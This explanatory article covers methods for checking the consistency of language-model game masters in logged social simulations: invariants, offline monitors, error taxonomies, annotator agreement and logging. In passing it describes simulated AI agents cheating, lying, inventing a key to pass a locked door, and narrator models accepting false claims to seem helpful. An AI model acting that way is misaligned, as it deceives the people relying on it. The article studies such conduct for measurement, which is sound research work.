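# Checking game-master consistency and world-state invariants in logged language-model simulations

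## Game masters, simulation logs and the properties tested on them

Some computer simulations use language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to play the people in them. Each player reads a description of its surroundings in ordinary English and writes back what it will try to do. In many of these simulations, another language model and any code around it determine the results of the players' actions and narrate the simulated world. Together they are called the game master. Researchers build these simulations to study conduct, such as whether a seller cheats when cheating would be profitable. They run the scenario many times, keep a log of each run and count the runs in which a player broke the rule under study.

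The game master writes much of that log. If it makes a mistake about who holds what, the log can include misconduct that no player committed or omit misconduct that one did. Checking a game master's consistency means finding such errors and working out how they changed the count of misconduct.

In a classical agent-based model, explicit code governs every agent, so a researcher can inspect each rule and replay each run. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of giving a language model one small part of such a simulation. They used Schelling's model of segregation, in which agents on a grid move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group, and had a language model classify the neighbours of one agent out of roughly 320. Some of the smaller language models misclassified neighbours or called the wrong functions. The larger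 ones passed, and the segregation dynamics did not change, though the runs took much longer. This result is reassuring only for a very narrow task, whereas a game master is involved in every event in a run. Blando and colleagues warn that a language model's failures inside the loop may affect the whole system, not just one agent.

### One step of the loop

The standard vocabulary here comes from Concordia, a software library that Google DeepMind released in 2023. The idea of a game master comes from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, where one person at the table tells the story and rules on what the others' characters manage to do. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, give Concordia's game master four duties:

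1. to maintain a consistent and grounded state of the world in which the players interact;
2. to tell the players the observable part of that state;
3. to decide what the players' actions do to the world and to each other;
4. to resolve what happens when actions from several players conflict.

For example, in a small simulated shop, Ana has 10 coins, and Ben has no coins but has a lantern on his shelf, which he sells for 6. The scenario's designer has made the coins grounded variables, meaning that the program explicitly stores and updates each player's balance. The lantern has no variable, so its location is recorded only in the game master's narration.

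The game master consists partly of components, modules that each handle one aspect of the world, such as where everybody is. At the start of Ana's turn, each component updates itself and sends her the part of its state that she should know. For example, a location component would send Ana her own location but not the others'. The game master then prompts Ana to act, and her model writes that Ana holds out 6 coins to Ben. This is an attempted action, which has no effect until the game master rules on it. The components update again based on the attempt, and the game master gathers their states into a prompt. It works through a chain of intermediate questions and produces an event statement, a sentence or so describing what happened, which it adds to its memory. The components then update once more, changing the coin balances if money has changed hands. A component may also determine that Ben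 noticed the event and send him an observation of it. Finally, the game master checks with each component whether the episode should end.

Vezhnevets and colleagues write the central draw as

$$e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(z_t), a_t)$$

where $p$ is the language model, $a_t$ the attempted action, $z_t$ the current states of the game master's components, and $f^e$ a function that formats those states into a prompt. The event statement $e_t$ is a sample from the model. Observations come from the same kind of draw: player $i$ receives $o^i_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^o(z_{t+1}))$, or nothing at all if the game master judges that the player did not notice.

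Under this formula, the same attempt in the same situation can turn out differently on two runs, so researchers need many runs. The formula conditions the draw only on the current attempt $a_t$ and the component states $z_t$, not on the full history of the run, so information about earlier turns can reach the model only through $z_t$. The game master's memory is associative, so a component looks up entries that seem relevant and summarises them. If the lookup misses the sentence in which Ben parted with his lantern, that sentence cannot affect what the game master writes next. Consistency is the first duty on the list, but the draw does not enforce it.

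Grounded variables are the exception, and Vezhnevets and colleagues call providing them the game master's most important responsibility. The game master determines how an event changes each variable, records the change and checks that the new value is valid. If Ana had 10 coins and tried to pay 12, the game master would tell her that the action was invalid. These checks cover only the variables the designer chose to ground. One of Concordia's example scenarios, in which players trade magic beans for money, has an inventory component, so the designer of Ben's shop could have tracked the lantern as well.

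Concordia can process several players' turns concurrently, which saves a lot of waiting but, according to the 2023 paper, often leads to inconsistencies.

Later users have extended the loop. *Doing Things with Words* (2025), a study of how well simulated agents reason about other minds, had its players choose from multiple-choice options and added a component to the game master that runs after each update. The game master already determines what a player did, and the new component determines whether that action affected one or more agents, and how.

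### A game master assembled from parts

*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas et al., 2025) presents a redesign by Google DeepMind's team, based on a pattern from video-game software. In this pattern, an entity is little more than a named container, and everything it can do comes from the components attached to it. Players and the game master are both entities, so a designer can take the game master apart and reassemble it in the same way as a player.

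Two calls, observe and act, drive an entity. When the engine calls on it to act, any number of context components supply information, and exactly one acting component turns that information into a single action. Components can combine ordinary Python code and language-model calls in any proportion. Some game masters may narrate whatever the model generates, while hard-coded guardrails tightly confine others, and most scenarios fall somewhere between. In the shop, a line of Python can subtract 6 from 10 while the model handles the furniture, the weather and the lantern. The designer also chooses whether the engine is sequential, with one player acting at a time; simultaneous, with all players acting in the same time step; or asynchronous, with players acting whenever they like, as on social media.

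Because of this flexibility, readers need to know more than that a simulation used a Concordia game master. One laboratory's version may store every object in code, while another's may improvise all of them. United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) describes a release with the level of detail readers need. The university built a web tool on Concordia and published the exact copy of version 2.4.0 used for its results, including two small patches to the game master.

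### From a trace to a violation rate

A trace is the ordered record of one run: the attempted actions, event statements and observations, and the stored state at each step. Concordia records much of this. Vezhnevets and colleagues point out that each episode leaves a complete trace of component states and the resulting actions, and they propose using it to audit whether an action was reasonable given the states behind it. If it was not, the language model is at fault; if it was reasonable but still undesirable, the fault lies in the components. This is a sensible way to examine a player, but it does not check whether the information the player had was true of the simulated world.

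The property is the claim about players' conduct that the runs are meant to test. In the shop it is that whoever accepts payment hands over the goods within three turns. Written out, for every turn $t$,

$$\text{accept}(t) \Rightarrow \text{deliver}(t+1) \lor \text{deliver}(t+2) \lor \text{deliver}(t+3)$$

with the same player accepting and delivering. The deadline is there for a reason. Runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks executions of a system instead of its design, has long distinguished demands that something good eventually happens from demands that nothing bad happens. *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) gives the practical upshot: a finite trace cannot properly settle the first kind, whereas it can show a violation of the second. If the rule were merely that Ben delivers eventually, he could always be about to deliver when the log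 stops. With three turns allowed, failure happens at a definite point.

An invariant is a condition on the world that must hold at every step, or from each step to the next, whatever the players do. For example, Ana's and Ben's coins add up to 10 as long as nobody else enters the shop, the lantern is in only one place at a time, and once Ana holds the lantern, she keeps it until an event moves it. A property differs in that players can break it, as Ben can break his promise, and the experiment tests whether they will. Because players only attempt actions and the game master decides the results, no player can put the lantern in two places, so a broken invariant points to a fault in the game master or the code around it.

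A monitor is a program that reads a trace step by step and reports whether a formal condition, either a property or an invariant, holds. Perotti and Boella (2013), in *RuleRunner technical report*, distinguish monitors that work online, while the system runs, from those that work offline on recorded executions. Logged simulations need offline monitors. A monitor also needs an inconclusive verdict for cases in which later events could still change the answer, and the definition in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) includes one. If Ben has taken the coins and the run ends one turn later, the verdict on Ben should be inconclusive, and the researcher has to decide beforehand how to count such runs.

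*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) presents a monitor for faults that arise when several language-model agents work on shared data, with a machine-checked proof that the monitor matches its specification. The monitor checks whether an observed execution satisfies a property, but does not verify the system that produced the execution. If the record of an execution is false, even a flawless monitor's verdict will be correct only for that record.

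The violation rate is the probability that a run breaks the property. To estimate it, researchers run many simulations, test each trace and take the share that fail. Computer scientists call this way of working statistical model checking. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, treat each simulation as one flip of a weighted coin. Let $b_i = 1$ if run $i$ breaks the property and $b_i = 0$ if it does not. After $n$ runs the estimate is

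$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i$$

Their overview concentrates on a yes-or-no version of the problem, whether the probability exceeds a chosen threshold, but the components are the same. The method is attractive because it has few requirements. The system has to be executable, and a finite run has to settle the property. However, the guarantees are only probabilistic, and high accuracy needs a great many runs. The system also has to be purely probabilistic, with no choices left outside the probability distribution. A language-model simulation can fail this last condition if somebody edits the game master's prompt halfway through the experiment, because the runs then come from two distributions and the pooled rate describes neither.

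MultiVeStA, the tool Blando and colleagues used, needs only three operations from a simulator: reset with a fresh random seed, advance one step, and evaluate some quantity in the current state. It uses these to produce an estimate with a confidence interval. The third operation poses no problem in Schelling's model, where the state is a grid in the computer's memory. In Ben's shop, however, evaluating anything except the coins means reading what the game master wrote.

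### The lantern log

Here is one run, with one player acting per turn.

| Turn | Attempted action | Event statement | Coins (Ana / Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ben offers Ana the lantern for 6 coins. | Ben offers Ana the lantern on his shelf for 6 coins. | 10 / 0 |
| 2 | Ana agrees and holds out 6 coins. | Ana agrees to the price and holds out 6 coins. | 10 / 0 |
| 3 | Ben takes the coins. | Ben takes the 6 coins and drops them in his till. | 4 / 6 |
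| 4 | Ana asks if the lantern needs oil. | Ana asks Ben if the lantern needs oil. | 4 / 6 |
| 5 | Ben says it is full and hands it to her. | Ben says the lantern is full and hands it to Ana. | 4 / 6 |
| 6 | Ana looks round the shop before leaving. | Ana looks round. The till is shut and the lantern stands on Ben's shelf. | 4 / 6 |

Ben accepted payment on turn 3, so he had until turn 6 to deliver the lantern, and he delivered it on turn 5. On turn 6 the game master put the lantern back on the shelf, perhaps because its memory lookup returned the line from turn 1 and missed the one from turn 5. The balances add up to 10 in every row, so a check on the coins passes, but the log violates the invariant that a held object stays with its holder until an event moves it.

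Whether Ben now counts as a cheat depends on how the researcher turned the property into a test. A monitor that searches turns 4 to 6 for a delivery finds one and records no violation, but a monitor that checks who has the goods at the deadline records a violation, because Ben has both the money and the lantern. The first test would also pass a seller who hands over the goods and takes them back a moment later, which is a good reason to check the final state. A language model that judges the log in separate stretches could also get Ben's case wrong if its stretch began after turn 5.

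The error can also affect what the characters do next. Ana receives the sentence from turn 6 as an observation, so if the run continued she might well accuse Ben, and Ben might apologise for a fraud he never committed. Both would be behaving reasonably, because the world had changed without their knowledge.

Published evaluations have scored agents on outcomes that the game master generated. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that a language-model reward model did this in the 2024 NeurIPS Concordia Contest, which drew 197 participants and 25 final teams. An agent in Ben's position could therefore lose points because of a sentence it had no part in.

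*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026), a study of corruption, is the clearest case. It used Concordia to simulate governments of 21 to 28 institutions, each a language-model agent, under three stylised constitutions. A separate language model judged each transcript in segments, and a run counted as a governance failure if at least one segment crossed the thresholds. The reported rate is the share of runs that failed, out of 8 to 12 for each pairing of model and constitution. GPT-5 mini had a rate of 87.5%, or seven runs out of eight, under the constitution labelled "communist".

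They recognized that the simulator itself might produce corruption, so they kept the game master "strictly reactive". It injected no corruption-related events and left decisions to the agents, and its prompt specified no preferred outcomes. These restrictions help keep the game master from steering the story, but they do much less to keep it from losing track of earlier events. They also compared the judge with human annotators on 200 segments, and the annotators found corruption in 82% of the segments that the judge flagged. Because the annotators read the same transcripts as the judge, their agreement is evidence that the judge read the narration correctly, but not that the narration was consistent with what the agents had done.

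Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru acknowledge in their limitations that they cannot rule out that their main finding, that the form of government matters more than the choice of model, partly reflects how the game master routes interactions, resolves contested actions or structures the history that agents see. With eight runs in a cell, one spurious violation like Ben's moves the rate by 12.5 percentage points. It is therefore unclear how much of a measured violation rate is due to the players and how much to the game master.

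## Deciding what counts as a game-master error

To separate the game master's share of a violation rate from the players' share, somebody has to go through the logs and mark the game master's errors. Two people will mark different lines unless they share a definition, and research on fiction offers a starting point. The lantern that returns to Ben's shelf is what film critics call a plot hole. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, formally define the most general kind, the continuity error. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of propositions true in a story $f$. A proposition $\phi_e$ in that set is a continuity error if

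$$\text{isTrue}(f, \mathcal{F} \setminus \{\phi_e\}) \Rightarrow \text{isTrue}(f, \neg\phi_e)$$

If you take $\phi_e$ out, the rest of the story implies that $\phi_e$ is false. For example, without the line that puts the lantern on the shelf on turn 6, the rest of the log implies that Ana has it.

Readers also use knowledge that isn't in the story, so Ahuja and colleagues give a second version that adds the reader's beliefs about the world, unless the story gives a reason to drop them. Their example is *Citizen Kane*, in which Kane dies alone and reporters then spend the film investigating his last words. The film never states that nobody can hear a man who is alone, but viewers know it.

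The definition needs two additions to work on a log. Each proposition needs a turn number, because the lantern can be on the shelf on turn 1 and in Ana's hands on turn 5 without contradiction. The definition also needs a rule for choosing between two lines that conflict. Without one, a checker could accept that the lantern is on the shelf on turn 6 and conclude that the delivery on turn 5 was the mistake. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of contradictions in long machine-written stories, adopts the convention that the earlier text is true and judges later text against it. That convention suits simulations particularly well, because the players have already acted on the earlier text.

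### Seven kinds of error

The table gives an invented excerpt from Ben's shop for each kind of error.

| Error | Already in the log or the scenario | What the game master then writes |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction of an established fact | At nine, Ben bolts the back door. | At ten, the back door has stood open all morning. |
| Forgotten state | Rain soaks the firewood in the yard. | A minute later, Ana puts a match to the firewood and it blazes up. |
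| Impossible action allowed | Ana tries to put the iron stove in her pocket. | Ana pockets the stove and leaves. |
| Scenario rule broken | Rule: the till locks itself at the closing bell. The bell rings, and Ben tries the till. | The till slides open and Ben takes out 2 coins. |
| Player's action ignored or undone | Ben tries to hand Ana the lantern. | Ben thinks better of it and keeps the lantern. |
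| Information revealed to a character who could not have it | Alone in the back room, Ben waters the lamp oil. | Observation sent to Ana: Ben offers you the watered oil. |
| Change that should have happened by itself | Rule: Ben's rent of 1 coin leaves the till every morning. Last night it held 6 coins. | Morning comes, and Ben opens the shop with 6 coins in the till. |

Annotators check the new line against something different for each kind of error. For a contradiction, they compare it with an earlier line that it conflicts with. Forgotten state is harder to see because the new line doesn't say that the wood is dry, but the outcome only makes sense if the rain never fell. The pocketed stove doesn't conflict with any earlier line, and annotators need only ordinary knowledge of stoves to recognize the error.

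To identify cases where the game master ignores or undoes an action, the annotator must compare the event statement with the attempt. This error matters most for a study of conduct, because it replaces the player's decision with another. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from a game based on *From Russia with Love* in which the player sent a message, but the narrator had the player delete it unsent. The paper's benchmark allows a narrator to block or redirect an action only if the narrator acknowledges the attempt and explains the result.

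Leaked information may appear only in one player's observation, so checking the event statements alone will miss it. When the error is that something should have changed but didn't, there may be no false sentence to quote. Ahuja and colleagues give an example from *The Dark Knight Rises*, where police officers trapped underground for months walk out clean-shaven.

Researchers need to prune lists of errors made for fiction before using them on a simulation. Li and colleagues list 19 subtypes, including violations of social norms and of a world's core rules. Ahuja and colleagues count out-of-character behaviour as a continuity error. If the scenario describes Ben as honest and he cheats Ana, a critic may call it bad writing, but for the researcher it is a result. A scenario rule belongs in the table only if players cannot break it. A rule that the till locks itself qualifies, but a rule that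 sellers hand over what they sell does not, because Ben can keep a lantern he has sold.

### Things that only look like errors

Characters lie and make mistakes. If Ben tells Ana that he has no lanterns left while one stands on the shelf, he contradicts the narration, but the game master has made no error. Ahuja and colleagues found that language models looking for plot holes often mistook a character's bluff or false friendliness for an inconsistency. Such mistakes would seriously harm a study of misconduct, because the researcher wants to count the lies.

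Two statements in a log can also seem contradictory when an event between them explains the change. Ahuja and colleagues tested a simple detector that judges whether pairs of sentences contradict each other. It caught every story with a planted error, but only 52% of the stories it flagged had one, in a set where half did. It flagged nearly everything because sound stories often contain pairs of sentences that look incompatible in isolation. A summary can also create a contradiction by leaving out the event that explains a change. In one tale, a dragon sleeps for a year, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. A model's summary left out the waking, so the dragon chased the prince while still asleep. Annotators should therefore work from the full log.

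The game master may settle details that no earlier line has fixed. If no line has given the lantern's colour, the game master may make it green on turn 8, and a red lantern would be an error only after that. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a detail has been fixed. Ma and colleagues point out that when facts are only implicit in a transcript, evaluators may disagree about whether a given fact exists at all.

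Finally, an outcome can be surprising and still permitted. The game master's event statements are sampled from a model, so over many runs a few unlikely events should happen, such as a thief emptying the till or Ana tripping and breaking the lantern. Ahuja and colleagues saw models flag magic in fairy tales as an error and interpret rules too broadly. One character said he would "not try any suit more than once", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a contradiction when he tried on several different suits.

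### A procedure for labelling

These distinctions can be put as five questions, asked in order about each suspicious line.

1. Who asserted it? If the line only reports what a character says or believes, it is not a game-master error, even if it is false. If the narration asserts it, go on.
2. Was the earlier fact established, or did somebody only believe it? A fact is established if the narration stated it, the scenario description includes it or a grounded variable stores it. If there is no established fact, go straight to the rules.
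3. Does any logged event explain the change? The event has to appear between the two lines or in the new line itself. If there is none, the line is an error.
4. Does a rule forbid it? The rules include the scenario's written ones, ordinary physical knowledge, any changes due by a certain time, the limits on what each character can know, and the requirement that an outcome respond to the attempt. If nothing forbids it, the outcome stands.
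5. Could the error alter the verdict on the property? This decides how much the error matters, not whether it is one.

The question about intervening events is the hardest to settle, because no log records everything. In another of Ma and colleagues' cases, from *Alien*, the established facts put Dallas on the bridge, and the narrator then described him standing in a doorway. A generous reader could assume that he walked there. Ma and colleagues count it as a conflict because the text itself has to establish such a change, although their second-pass check drops a reported conflict that rests only on a missing bridging detail. The rule can be stricter for a simulation. An annotator may assume small unlogged steps by the world or by characters whom no player controls, but never a step that a player would have had to choose. For example, the annotator can't assume that Ana put the lantern back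 on the shelf, because her model would have had to attempt it.

The annotator also needs to see the whole log. In the stories that Li and colleagues tested, contradictions about geography came, on average, 31% of the story's length after the fact they contradicted. An annotator who sees only ten turns at a time would often be unable to catch such contradictions.

The question about the verdict comes last because someone who knows that a label will clear or convict Ben may read the earlier lines more kindly or more harshly. The safest arrangement is for one person to label the errors without seeing the monitor's verdict and for another to work out afterwards which errors could have changed it. Ahuja and colleagues cite the narrative theorist Marie-Laure Ryan, who makes a similar distinction in fiction between harmless plot holes and those that damage the plot. For example, Doctor Watson's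 war wound moves from one part of his body to another between two Sherlock Holmes stories without harming the mysteries. Ahuja and colleagues group both kinds together. For a violation rate, it is better to label both as errors and record separately whether each could affect the verdict.

In the lantern log, the narration on turn 6, not a character, puts the lantern on Ben's shelf. But the narration on turn 5 established that Ben handed it to Ana, and the only action attempted in between is Ana's look round the shop, which moves nothing. Under the procedure, this is enough to make the turn 6 line an error. The line also violates the invariant that a held object stays with its holder. The error could change the verdict, depending on which test of delivery the monitor uses.

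The log refers to "the lantern" throughout and never introduces a second one. If turn 6 had mentioned "a lantern", Ben might have owned two, and the case would be doubtful. The right class is contradiction of an established fact, not "forgotten state". A missed memory lookup may well have caused the error, but the annotator can see only the text and would be guessing at the cause.

### When the player is partly to blame

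Ma and colleagues describe a narrator that has placed the only key inside a locked room. The player then says, "I already took the key yesterday." Suppose the game master accepts this claim and the door opens.

There is a good case for blaming the player, because without its false claim there would have been no contradiction. A player that invents a key to get through a door may also be showing the kind of cheating the researcher wants to measure, and recording the incident only as a game-master error would hide that.

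The argument for blaming the game master is that its job is to rule on what players attempt. It had the fact about the key, so it should have answered that the player's pocket was empty. Ma and colleagues take this view in their benchmark, which deliberately uses a difficult player and scores the narrator. The narrator is instructed not to accept facts or resources that a player has invented. They suggest that models often accept such claims because they tend to produce responses that seem helpful, even at the expense of factual consistency.

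A player can also write the result into its own action, as in "Ana holds out 6 coins and Ben gladly gives her the lantern." If the game master copies this into the event statement, the log contains a delivery that Ben never chose. Ben might have been about to take the coins and keep the lantern, in which case the error hides a violation. Ana's model should not have written Ben's response, and Ma and colleagues instruct their simulated player not to narrate outcomes. But here too the game master decided what went into the event statement, and it could have recorded only Ana's offer and waited for Ben's turn.

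When a player asserts an unsupported fact or scripts another player's action, the sensible rule is to record the player's claim and the game master's response separately. The game master is responsible for whatever becomes true in the world, so accepting either kind of claim is a game-master error and refusing it is not. The player's claim gets its own flag whether or not the game master accepts it, and the flag counts as a property violation only if the property covers such claims. If the claim concerns something nobody had established, however, such as the location of a key, accepting it only fills in an open detail, although a careful designer would fix the location of anything so important. And if the player says it to another character instead of offering it as a fact about the world, it may simply be a lie.

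Under this rule, a pushy player will provoke more errors than a polite one, so the game master's error count depends partly on who is playing. That is acceptable as long as the rule is fixed before anyone starts labelling. A researcher who assigns blame case by case, while looking at the verdicts, can raise or lower the violation rate by changing who is blamed.

### The standard depends on the purpose

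Suppose the game master reveals on turn 9 that the lantern Ana bought was a painted fake and the real one never left the cellar. This could be a good twist in a story, but in the test of whether sellers deliver, it turns a completed delivery into a fraud that Ben's model never attempted.

Vezhnevets and colleagues offer terms for this difference. They adapt an essay by the game designer Ron Edwards on what people want from tabletop role-playing games, and distinguish three purposes that users of Concordia may have. An Evaluationist wants to compare AI systems and needs a fair test, with standard scenarios and clear measures of success. A Dramatist wants a good story. A Simulationist wants a model of a real social or causal process that is faithful enough to teach something about it. The same software can serve all three, but a single scenario cannot serve them equally well. Vezhnevets and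 colleagues warn that resolving events flexibly for the sake of the story may undermine the physical consistency that a Simulationist needs.

A simulation's purpose can even make an error useful. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that a Dramatist might give the antagonist knowledge of events in the third act to heighten the tension. In a study of how people bargain with incomplete information, giving a participant such knowledge would be a leak and could ruin the run.

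It also changes which errors matter most. An Evaluationist should worry about uneven treatment, such as a game master that accepts one contestant's invented key but rejects another's, because the ranking will then partly reflect the game master's rulings. To a Simulationist, rent that never falls due may matter more, because the sellers would face the wrong incentives even if the log were internally consistent.

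A researcher who estimates a violation rate is measuring something, whichever of these labels they prefer, so the Dramatist's latitude does not apply. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their yes-or-no judgement of consistency cannot distinguish a surprise ending from a mistake. In a simulation, the designer can remove most of that doubt by writing any planned twist into the scenario before the first run. A retroactive change that is not in the scenario then counts as an error, even if it reads well.

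### How far human annotators agree

Even with a procedure, people will disagree about what counts as an error, and evidence from fiction suggests that they disagree quite a lot. Ahuja and colleagues used language models to plant contradictions in short stories and kept the cases that a model judged contradictory in at least four out of five attempts. They showed each case to at least three people, with an explanation, and a majority accepted the contradiction in only about 70% of cases.

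Finding an error without help is harder than confirming one. The same team asked nine undergraduates studying English whether stories contained a continuity error, collecting three answers per story for 50 stories. The students were right 76% of the time. When they reported an error, there usually was one (precision 0.84), but they missed more than a third of the flawed stories (recall 0.64).

Li and colleagues report a far worse result. Two professional web novelists read 200 stories containing 1,000 planted errors and found 171 of them (17%), while the team's automated checker found 550. I would not treat 17% as the most that people can find.

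The novelists earned a dollar a story, which gave them little reason to reread, and they finished all 200 within two days. A language model had planted the errors, and judging by Ahuja and colleagues' acceptance rate, most readers would probably not recognise some of them as errors.

A few published stories used as error-free examples also contained real errors. Ahuja and colleagues had people check the errors that models flagged in the original, unaltered stories. A majority of the checkers upheld 2 of 54 flags from GPT-4o-mini and 4 of 17 from o3-mini.

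Ma and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They asked experts to review 100 final verdicts from their automated auditor, and the experts disputed only four, all borderline cases about whether something had changed or whether a character had learned something. But the experts were checking existing verdicts, which is easier than reaching their own. In a separate review, three experts looked for ambiguities in the benchmark's 100 scenario specifications. They flagged two, two and three specifications, with no overlap.

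That pattern shows why a bare percentage of agreement can mislead. *Frankentext* (2025), a study of stories stitched together from fragments of existing text, reports raw agreement between 0.67 and 0.97 on judgements of single stories. It also warns that high raw agreement can go with low agreement once chance is taken into account, if one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is

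$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators check the same 100 event statements and each flags three, with no overlap. They agree on 94 statements, so $p_o = 0.94$. Two people flagging 3% at random would agree with probability $0.97^2 + 0.03^2 = 0.9418$, which makes $\kappa$ about $-0.03$. Their 94% agreement is no better than chance, and they have not agreed on a single error.

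Most lines in a simulation log are fine, so annotators can have high overall agreement even when they flag different lines as errors. They should therefore report how many flags they share as well as their overall agreement. Showing annotators the two conflicting lines side by side also helps, as does letting them answer "unclear" when the log doesn't contain enough information to decide.

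## Recording world state and checking invariants by program

Human annotators overlook errors partly because they have to remember a whole run. A program applies the same rule to every turn and gives the same result each time it checks the same log. It can check only what the log contains, so researchers have to decide what to save before the first run.

### What to save at each turn

The lantern log recorded each attempted action, the event statement and the coin balances. These are enough to follow the story, but many checks need more information. A full record of one turn has the fields below.

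| Field | On turn 6 of the lantern log | What nobody can check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted action | Ana looks round the shop before leaving | Whether the game master ignored or changed a player's decision |
| Game master's prompt | The component states and memory entries sent to the model | Whether the model had the fact that it contradicted |
| Game master's replies | Each intermediate answer and the final text, word for word | Where in the chain of questions the error arose |
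| Event statement | The lantern stands on Ben's shelf | Whether the narration contradicts itself |
| Observation sent to each player | Ana receives the line about the shelf; Ben receives nothing | Leaks, and whether a player acted on false information |
| State before and after | Coins 4 / 6, then 4 / 6 | Whether coins appeared or vanished, and when |
| Clock | Turn 6, and the time of day in the shop | Deadlines, and the order of simultaneous actions |
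| Model version and settings | The exact models, sampling settings and code version | Whether all the runs came from one distribution |

The attempted action is the most important field to log for a study of conduct. Suppose that in one run Ben's attempted action is to keep the lantern, and the game master writes, "The lantern stays on Ben's shelf." In another run his attempted action is to hand the lantern over, but the game master writes the same sentence. A log that holds only event statements would be identical for both runs, even though Ben cheated in the first and the game master made an error in the second.

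Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, turns this into a general test of whether a log is good enough. Let $\tau$ and $\tau'$ be any two runs that could occur, $obs$ the part of a run that reaches the monitor, and $b$ the correct answer to the question under study. The record is sufficient if

$$obs(\tau) = obs(\tau') \Rightarrow b(\tau) = b(\tau')$$

A record is insufficient if two runs could leave the same record but need different answers, because no monitor that reads only the record can be right about both. Researchers can check for this before running any simulations by trying to invent such a pair for each field they plan to leave out.

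The saved prompt helps diagnose errors. When the lantern returned to the shelf, an annotator could only guess that a memory lookup had missed the delivery. If the sentence from turn 5 is missing from the saved turn 6 prompt, the lookup failed. If it is there, the model contradicted it, which needs a different repair.

Saving the state both before and after each turn can reveal changes made between turns without an event. The state after turn 3 should equal the state before turn 4. If the two differ, something changed the world in between, such as a component that charged Ana twice.

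Deadlines need care because leaving uneventful turns out of the log can shift them. Ferrando points out that a rule that counts observations counts only those left after filtering. Suppose Ben has three turns to deliver, and the logger skips turn 4 because Ana only asked a question. A monitor that counts log entries will then give him until turn 7 instead of turn 6.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) examines logs of agents that call tools, which are ordinary programs such as a payment function. It proposes a similar list, with twelve fields per event: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval number, session number, state before, state after, and a label for the trust domain the data came from. A simulated shop has little use for approval numbers, but the source field would be useful because it can show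 whether the scenario fixed a detail, the game master narrated it, or a player only claimed it. A game master's log also needs the prompts, the replies and the separate observations, which the list omits.

### Why a random seed cannot replay a run

A random seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of pseudo-random choices. Anyone with the code and the seed can reproduce a run of an ordinary simulation, but these are not enough when a language model narrates.

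The seed controls the random draws in the researcher's own program, but the game master's reply often comes from a company's server, which may ignore the seed or run a newer model under the old name. Results can vary even on the researcher's own hardware, because computers round the numbers they add. The same numbers can give a slightly different sum when added in a different order, and the order can depend on how many other requests the processor is handling. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model writes. Later prompts then contain the changed word, and the two runs produce different stories.

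The remedy is to save every model reply, from the players as well as the game master. On replay, the program returns the saved reply wherever it would have called a model. It also rebuilds each prompt and compares it with the saved one. If the prompts first differ on turn 4, the code or the scenario has changed, and the saved replies from turn 4 onwards no longer correspond to the rebuilt prompts.

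Many questions can be answered without the simulation's code, because a new monitor can read the old log. Ferrando's software, AgenticRV, supports this kind of replay and prevents it from triggering live interventions. Kekatos and colleagues did most of their study on recorded runs, without calling a language model, so they could apply different rules to the same behaviour. However, saved replies cannot show what Ana would have done if turn 6 had been correct. Finding that out requires new calls to her model, and each call produces a new sample.

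### Seven families of invariant

Once the record exists, the researcher can write down the conditions that must hold in the world. Let $m_i(t)$ be the number of coins player $i$ has after turn $t$. Let $h_x(t)$ be 1 if the lantern is with $x$ after turn $t$ and 0 otherwise, where $x$ may be a person or a place such as the shelf. Let $O_i(t)$ be the set of facts in the observation sent to player $i$ after turn $t$, and let $O_i(0)$ be the set of facts in the player's starting description.

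| Family | Formula, for every turn $t$ | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Range | $m_i(t) \ge 0$ | Nobody has fewer than zero coins |
| Conservation | $\sum_i m_i(t) = \sum_i m_i(t-1) + \text{in}(t) - \text{out}(t)$ | Coins change hands but don't appear or vanish |
| Uniqueness | $\sum_x h_x(t) = 1$ | The lantern has exactly one holder |
| Persistence | $h_x(t-1) = 1 \land \neg\text{moved}(t) \Rightarrow h_x(t) = 1$ | The lantern stays put until an event moves it |
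| Precondition | $\text{pay}(i,c,t) \Rightarrow m_i(t-1) \ge c$ | Ana can pay only what she has |
| Ordering | $\text{open}(t) \Rightarrow \exists s \le t:\ \text{unbolt}(s)$ | A back door that starts the day bolted opens only after somebody unbolts it |
| Knowledge | $\text{use}(i,\phi,t) \Rightarrow \exists s < t:\ \phi \in O_i(s)$ | Nobody acts on a fact that they never observed |

The conservation check must include $\text{in}(t)$ and $\text{out}(t)$, the coins that enter and leave the shop. While the shop is closed to others, both are zero and the total stays at 10. If the scenario deducts 1 coin of rent from the till every morning, a rule that fixed the total at 10 would raise a false alarm each day.

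Uniqueness and persistence are similar rules, but turn 6 of the lantern log satisfies only uniqueness. The narration places the lantern on the shelf and nowhere else, so it has one holder. Persistence fails because Ana had the lantern on turn 5 and nothing moved it. A designer who wrote only the uniqueness rule would have missed the error.

An ordering rule, which refers to past events, is easier to check if the designer turns it into a precondition, which refers to a stored value. For the door, the designer can add a variable that records whether it is bolted. The rain-soaked firewood from the earlier examples needs a variable for whether the wood is wet and a precondition that only dry wood catches fire.

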